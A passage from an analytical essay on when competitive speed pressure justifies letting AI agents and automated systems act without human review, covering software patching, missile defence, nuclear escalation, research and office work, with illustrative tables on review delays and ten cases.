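Attackers can tell more easily than defenders whether they have succeeded. They can try an attack on their own copy of the software, and they lose little if it fails. Defenders have to check that a patch closes the flaw without breaking anything else, and then customers have to install it. Suppose an agent writes a patch in ten minutes, a person reviews it in four hours, testing takes two days and a typical customer installs it two weeks later. Dropping the review would shorten the total of 16 days by only 1%. Automatic installation would save far more time, but a faulty patch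 would then reach every customer at once, so the review would matter more.

The software's owner has some influence over whether attackers or defenders go first, though nobody decides it. If a friendly researcher finds the flaw, the owner can keep it secret until a patch is ready. Publishing the patch lets attackers look for the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. A company that runs the software only on its own servers can patch all of them before it announces anything.

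The case for letting a program act without human approval is strongest once an attack has begun. The program can cut off a suspicious connection in milliseconds. People can authorize this in advance because they can easily restore the connection later if the alarm was false.

### Missile defence and the decision to escalate

Missile defence requires speed, but it is more like meeting a deadline than winning a race. A ship's crew has to stop a missile before it hits, and doing so with ten seconds to spare is as good as doing so with a minute to spare. Absolute speed therefore matters more than relative speed.

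A missile that appears 25 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 83 seconds, which may leave time for a person to approve the response. At 1,000 metres a second, it arrives in 25 seconds. If ten of these faster missiles arrive at once, a person has an average of 2.5 seconds for each. A navy that expects such an attack has good reason to let a machine fire without a person approving each shot.

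Commanders can still choose when to switch on a missile-defense system and which part of the sky it covers. They also have to consider how often it would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, since nobody can reverse that error. A rival can shorten the time the system has to respond by building faster missiles or firing more of them at once, and Scharre's phrase "arms race in speed" describes this longer contest well.

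A decision to escalate a war, for example by launching nuclear missiles, is much less like trading. Striking first wins only if it destroys the other side's ability to strike back, and states make that harder by keeping some of their missiles on submarines at sea. A long-range missile can take about half an hour to arrive, which gives leaders little time to decide, but far more than a trading program has.

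The correct action is also very hard to recognise, as it was for Petrov in 1983. A trading firm can lose thousands of races and learn from them, whereas a state may get no second chance after a mistaken launch. Leaders can still feel pressure to act quickly if they fear losing the ability to retaliate. Better-protected missiles would reduce that fear without making either side's decisions faster.

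### Research and office work

Research and most office work reward good results more than slightly faster ones. Kang and colleagues count coding and mathematics among the tasks where a slow answer is acceptable if it is correct. Results in this kind of work also accumulate, so a laboratory that finishes an experiment a day later can still use the result in everything it does afterwards.

Some research prizes, such as credit for a discovery, go to whoever finishes first. Even then, human review may reduce a team's chance of winning only slightly. Suppose two equally good teams use AI agents on the same ten-day (240-hour) project, but only one team has a person review the work. That team has three reviews, each taking an hour after a three-hour wait for the reviewer, which adds 12 hours in total.

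Projects rarely take exactly as long as planned. The last column of the table shows how often the team with reviewers would still finish first if each team's time varied with a standard deviation of a fifth of the agents' working time.

| Agents' working time | Human reviews | Total delay from review | Delay as a share of the whole project | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 hours | 3, each after a wait | 12 hours | 5% | 43% |
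| 240 hours | 240, each after a wait | 960 hours | 80% | Almost none |
| 24 hours | 3, each after a wait | 12 hours | 33% | 4% |
| 24 hours | 3, with no wait | 3 hours | 11% | 33% |

Three reviews during a ten-day project lower the team's even chance by seven percentage points. If agents become ten times faster, the same 12 hours of review would remove nearly all of that chance. But the team spends nine of those hours waiting for the reviewer, and it can avoid the wait by having someone ready. It can also avoid the 240 separate reviews in the second row by approving a plan and a budget for a whole set of experiments.

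These chances matter only when the first team to finish takes everything. In most research the slower team keeps its results, and may gain more from catching an error than it loses by finishing half a day later. AI research could become an exception if machines did all of it. Even then, the danger would come from delays that add up over a long programme, and a lead of a few hours would matter little.

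In much office work, no one is competing to finish first. A company that finishes its annual accounts at noon gains nothing over one that finishes at three, provided both meet the deadline. Speed can win business when a customer writes to several firms and hires the first to reply. A firm in that position might let an AI agent answer enquiries without approval, but it could still have a person check the contract before anyone signs it.

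### Ten cases against the five questions

A question mark means the answer is uncertain, either because the evidence comes from simulations or because the answer depends on conditions that vary by case.

| Case | One prize that several want? | First to act takes it? | Correct action easy to recognise? | Recurs often? | Does anyone control the order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale quotes on an exchange | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The exchange |
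| Arbitrage on blockchains | Yes | On some blockchains | Yes | Yes | The sequencer or block builder |
| AI agents at retail brokers | When they herd (?) | Partly (?) | No | Yes | The exchange or trading firm |
| Shopping agents, ordinary goods | Yes, the customer's order | Often (?) | Usually | Yes | The buyer or marketplace |
| Shopping agents, scarce goods | Yes | Usually (?) | Yes | Yes (?) | The seller |
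| Software flaws | Yes, each unpatched computer | Usually | More easily for attackers | Yes | The software's owner, in part |
| Missile defence | No, there is a deadline | No, but lateness is fatal | Usually (?) | During an attack | Nobody |
| Escalation in war | Sometimes (?) | Rarely (?) | No | No | Nobody |
| AI research | Sometimes | Rarely (?) | Sometimes | Yes | Nobody |
| Most office work | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | The client or manager |
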